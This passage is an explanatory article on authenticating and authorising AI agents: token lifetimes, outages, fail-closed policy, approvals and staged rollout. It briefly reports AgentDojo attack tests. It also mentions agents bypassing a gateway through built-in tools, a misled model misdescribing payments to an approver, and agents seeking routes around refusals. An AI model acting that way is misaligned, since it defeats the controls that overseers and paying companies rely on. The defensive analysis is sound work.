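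Either way, the language model takes much longer. The model calls in Kodathala's tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds, so the worst case of 161 ms would add about 15% to the fastest call and 1% to the slowest. A person waiting for an agent would rarely notice the delay. It might noticeably slow a program that makes thousands of quick tool calls without consulting a model, so such a program should reuse tokens where it can.

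Kodathala uses a secret shared by the user and the gateway instead of a public-key signature. The shared secret is faster but, like an API key, it is weak evidence in a dispute with an outsider. Rajagopalan and Rao's signatures avoid this weakness and add a fifth of a millisecond per call, so the time saved also does little to justify the shared secret.

### When the identity service is down

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If it needs an identity service that works 99.95% of the time to handle requests, and the two fail independently, both are up 99.85% of the time (0.999 × 0.9995), so the service is unavailable for about 13 hours a year. A chain of four such services, each with its own identity service, would be unavailable for about 52 hours a year, compared with 35 without the identity services, again assuming independent failures.

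These figures are pessimistic because a service can verify a signed token with a stored key, so an outage at the issuer stops only agents that need a new token. If agents renew their one-hour tokens with at least 20 minutes left, a 15-minute outage stops nobody who already has one. With five-minute tokens, every agent's token would expire before the same outage ended. Very short lifetimes reduce the harm from theft but increase the harm from outages.

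Once the tokens have run out, the service has to either fail closed, refusing every request it cannot fully check, or fail open, accepting some of them anyway. In the earlier example, forty agents did work worth £2,000 an hour, so about 4.4 extra hours of downtime a year would cost some £8,800. One fraudulent payment of £18,000 every two years would cost about the same, which might tempt a manager to fail open.

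That comparison assumes that outages happen at random. An attacker who knows that the accounting service fails open can overload the identity service and send his payment while it is down. His chance of success then doesn't depend on how few hours of downtime there are, so a service that moves money should fail closed.

During an outage, a service that only returns meeting times could relax just the expiry check. It might accept a token that expired less than 30 minutes ago, as long as the signature, audience and proof of possession are still valid, and mark the request in the log. This gives someone who stole the token up to 30 more minutes to use it, but only if they also have the key. Administrators should make this choice for each operation in advance, because the person on call during an outage will be under pressure to switch off every check.

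The audit log is another dependency. A system that refuses to act when it cannot write to the log, as the invoice database did, needs a log that is more reliable than the service it records. Writing entries to local storage first and forwarding them later can help, though anyone who takes over the machine in the meantime could alter them.

### Owners, refusals and approvals

Computers can renew tokens automatically, but people have to know what each agent is for. In Gravitee's survey, fewer than one in ten organisations had a named person formally accountable for what agents do. Suppose the company with 10,000 agents gives each one an owner, who spends ten minutes twice a year confirming that the agent is still needed and that its permissions are right. These reviews take about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time jobs. If 15% of the agents lose their owner each year because people leave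 or change jobs, the company has to find new owners for about six agents every working day.

A review is only useful if someone acts on it. Only 9% of the organisations in Postman's survey had a process for retiring agents, according to Help Net Security. Zscaler knew it no longer used Drift and still left the token active, so even a known retirement needs a date and somebody to carry it out. It is safer to retire agents by default, for example by letting a registration lapse after 90 days unless someone confirms it. This could also retire a useful agent while its owner is on holiday, so the reminder to confirm should go to a deputy as well.

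Somebody also has to write the policies. One rule for every combination of 10,000 agents and 8 services would mean 80,000 rules. Rajagopalan and Rao let each team's policy inherit from its department's and the company's, and claim that the number of policies then grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, plus the number of resources. But the logarithm measures the depth of the hierarchy, not the number of teams in it. With ten agents in each team, ten teams in each department and ten departments in each division, 1,111 units may each need a policy. That is far fewer than 80,000, but many more than the handful the logarithm gives.

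Strict rules will sometimes block legitimate work. Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents under attack, with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. It stopped all seven harmful calls that the two models attempted. It also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The attacks had already failed without the gateway, so on this test it blocked legitimate work with no measurable benefit, as Kodathala more or less acknowledges. The size of the drop is uncertain because each condition had only 20 combinations of task and attack, but every company eventually needs to make a first payment to a new payee, which this policy would block.

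Wrongful refusals also weaken security if people respond by giving agents broader permissions. A clerk whose agent fails on the last day of the month wants the payments to go out, and the quickest fix is often to grant the agent every permission in the list. A refusal should therefore reach someone who can correct the specific rule within minutes. Kodathala also found that when two agent programs kept their built-in tools for files, commands and web access, the model used those and never called the gateway. Operators have to disable such tools and check after each update that they are still disabled.

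When an agent tries to pay a new payee, asking a person to approve the payment is a good alternative to refusing it. But NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" without reading, which limits how often this works. Suppose an agent asks a clerk to approve 120 actions a day, and one in 5,000 is harmful. At 20 seconds each, she spends 40 minutes a day on approvals and meets a harmful request about once in 42 working days, so almost every request she sees is safe to approve.

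If the agent asks only about new payees and payments above £500, she might get three requests a day and have time to look up the supplier. If those requests include all the harmful ones, one in 125 is harmful, which is a higher share than before but still low. Each request should show her the payee and the amount as the accounting service recorded them, because a misled model might describe the payment wrongly. Small routine payments can go through without her approval, up to a daily limit that the service enforces.

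### Changing over in stages

A service that begins refusing shared keys without notice will probably break programs that nobody knew about. It can find most of them first by running the new checks without acting on the results.

| Stage | What happens to a request that fails the checks | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The service accepts it while staff trace its credential to an owner | Every credential in the logs has an owner or a removal date |
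| Log only | The service accepts it and records which check it failed | Staff can explain every failure over a full business cycle |
| Warn | The service accepts it and tells the owner when refusals will start | Each owner has moved to a separate credential or has an exception |
| Refuse | The service replies 401 or 403 | The exceptions have run out |

Taking an inventory of agents will take longest at most companies. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations that Postman surveyed keep a list of their agents, according to Help Net Security. The service's logs are the best place to start, since they show which credentials are in use. Staff should also search code, settings files and the bills from model providers. When they find one key in forty files, they still have to ask each team which agents use it.

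The log-only stage has to include the end of a quarter and run long enough to catch other rare jobs, because a four-week trial can miss a program that files tax returns once a quarter. Staff should sort the failures by cause, since a wrong clock, an expired certificate and an agent that lacks permission need different repairs. An attacker with a shared key keeps his access during this stage, so the service should immediately block factory passwords and any key known to have leaked.

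A service can include the date when refusals will start in its replies, but most calling programs will ignore it, so the company also has to contact their owners. Short trial refusals work better. If the service refuses shared keys for ten minutes on a Tuesday morning outside payroll week, with staff ready to help, the remaining users will call, and the company will learn whether its agents recover properly from a 401.

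A service can start by refusing default accounts and anonymous requests to change data, then refuse shared keys that can move money or alter records, and then shared keys for reading private information. It may decide never to refuse shared keys for harmless public data. Administrators should be able to undo each step separately, so that a fault in the payroll checks, for example, doesn't force them to lift the other restrictions.

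Some systems will not be ready in time. An old system that accepts only a static key can sit behind a gateway that checks each agent, as in the chains between companies. For anything else, an exception should specify one credential, the operations it covers, the reason, an owner and an end date, which the service should enforce automatically. A 90-day exception that takes ten minutes to renew can become permanent. Requiring a more senior person to approve each renewal alerts somebody who can pay for the repair to the delay. Charging the owner's budget for the risk also helps, since revoking a shared key later would stop every agent that uses it.

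If the identity service fails on the day salaries are due, somebody must still be able to submit the payments. This emergency route cannot depend on the failed service, so the company has to keep a long-lived credential ready. It can at least give each person on call a separate hardware key, so that the credential is not shared. Two people should have to approve each use, every use should alert the security team, and the access should end after an hour or so. Agents should not have this route at all, because it would give an agent looking for a way around a refusal one more credential to find.

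Rajagopalan and Rao allow no overrides, because an override would invalidate their proof that combining policies can never add permissions. Instead, an administrator creates a temporary group whose membership expires. The proof also means that no group can gain access to anything the company's base policy denies, so this works only if the administrators foresaw the emergency when they wrote that policy. The restriction is reasonable for known emergencies, such as an identity service failing on payday. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, a person would have to change the base policy itself, and the log should record who changed it, why, and when it was changed back.
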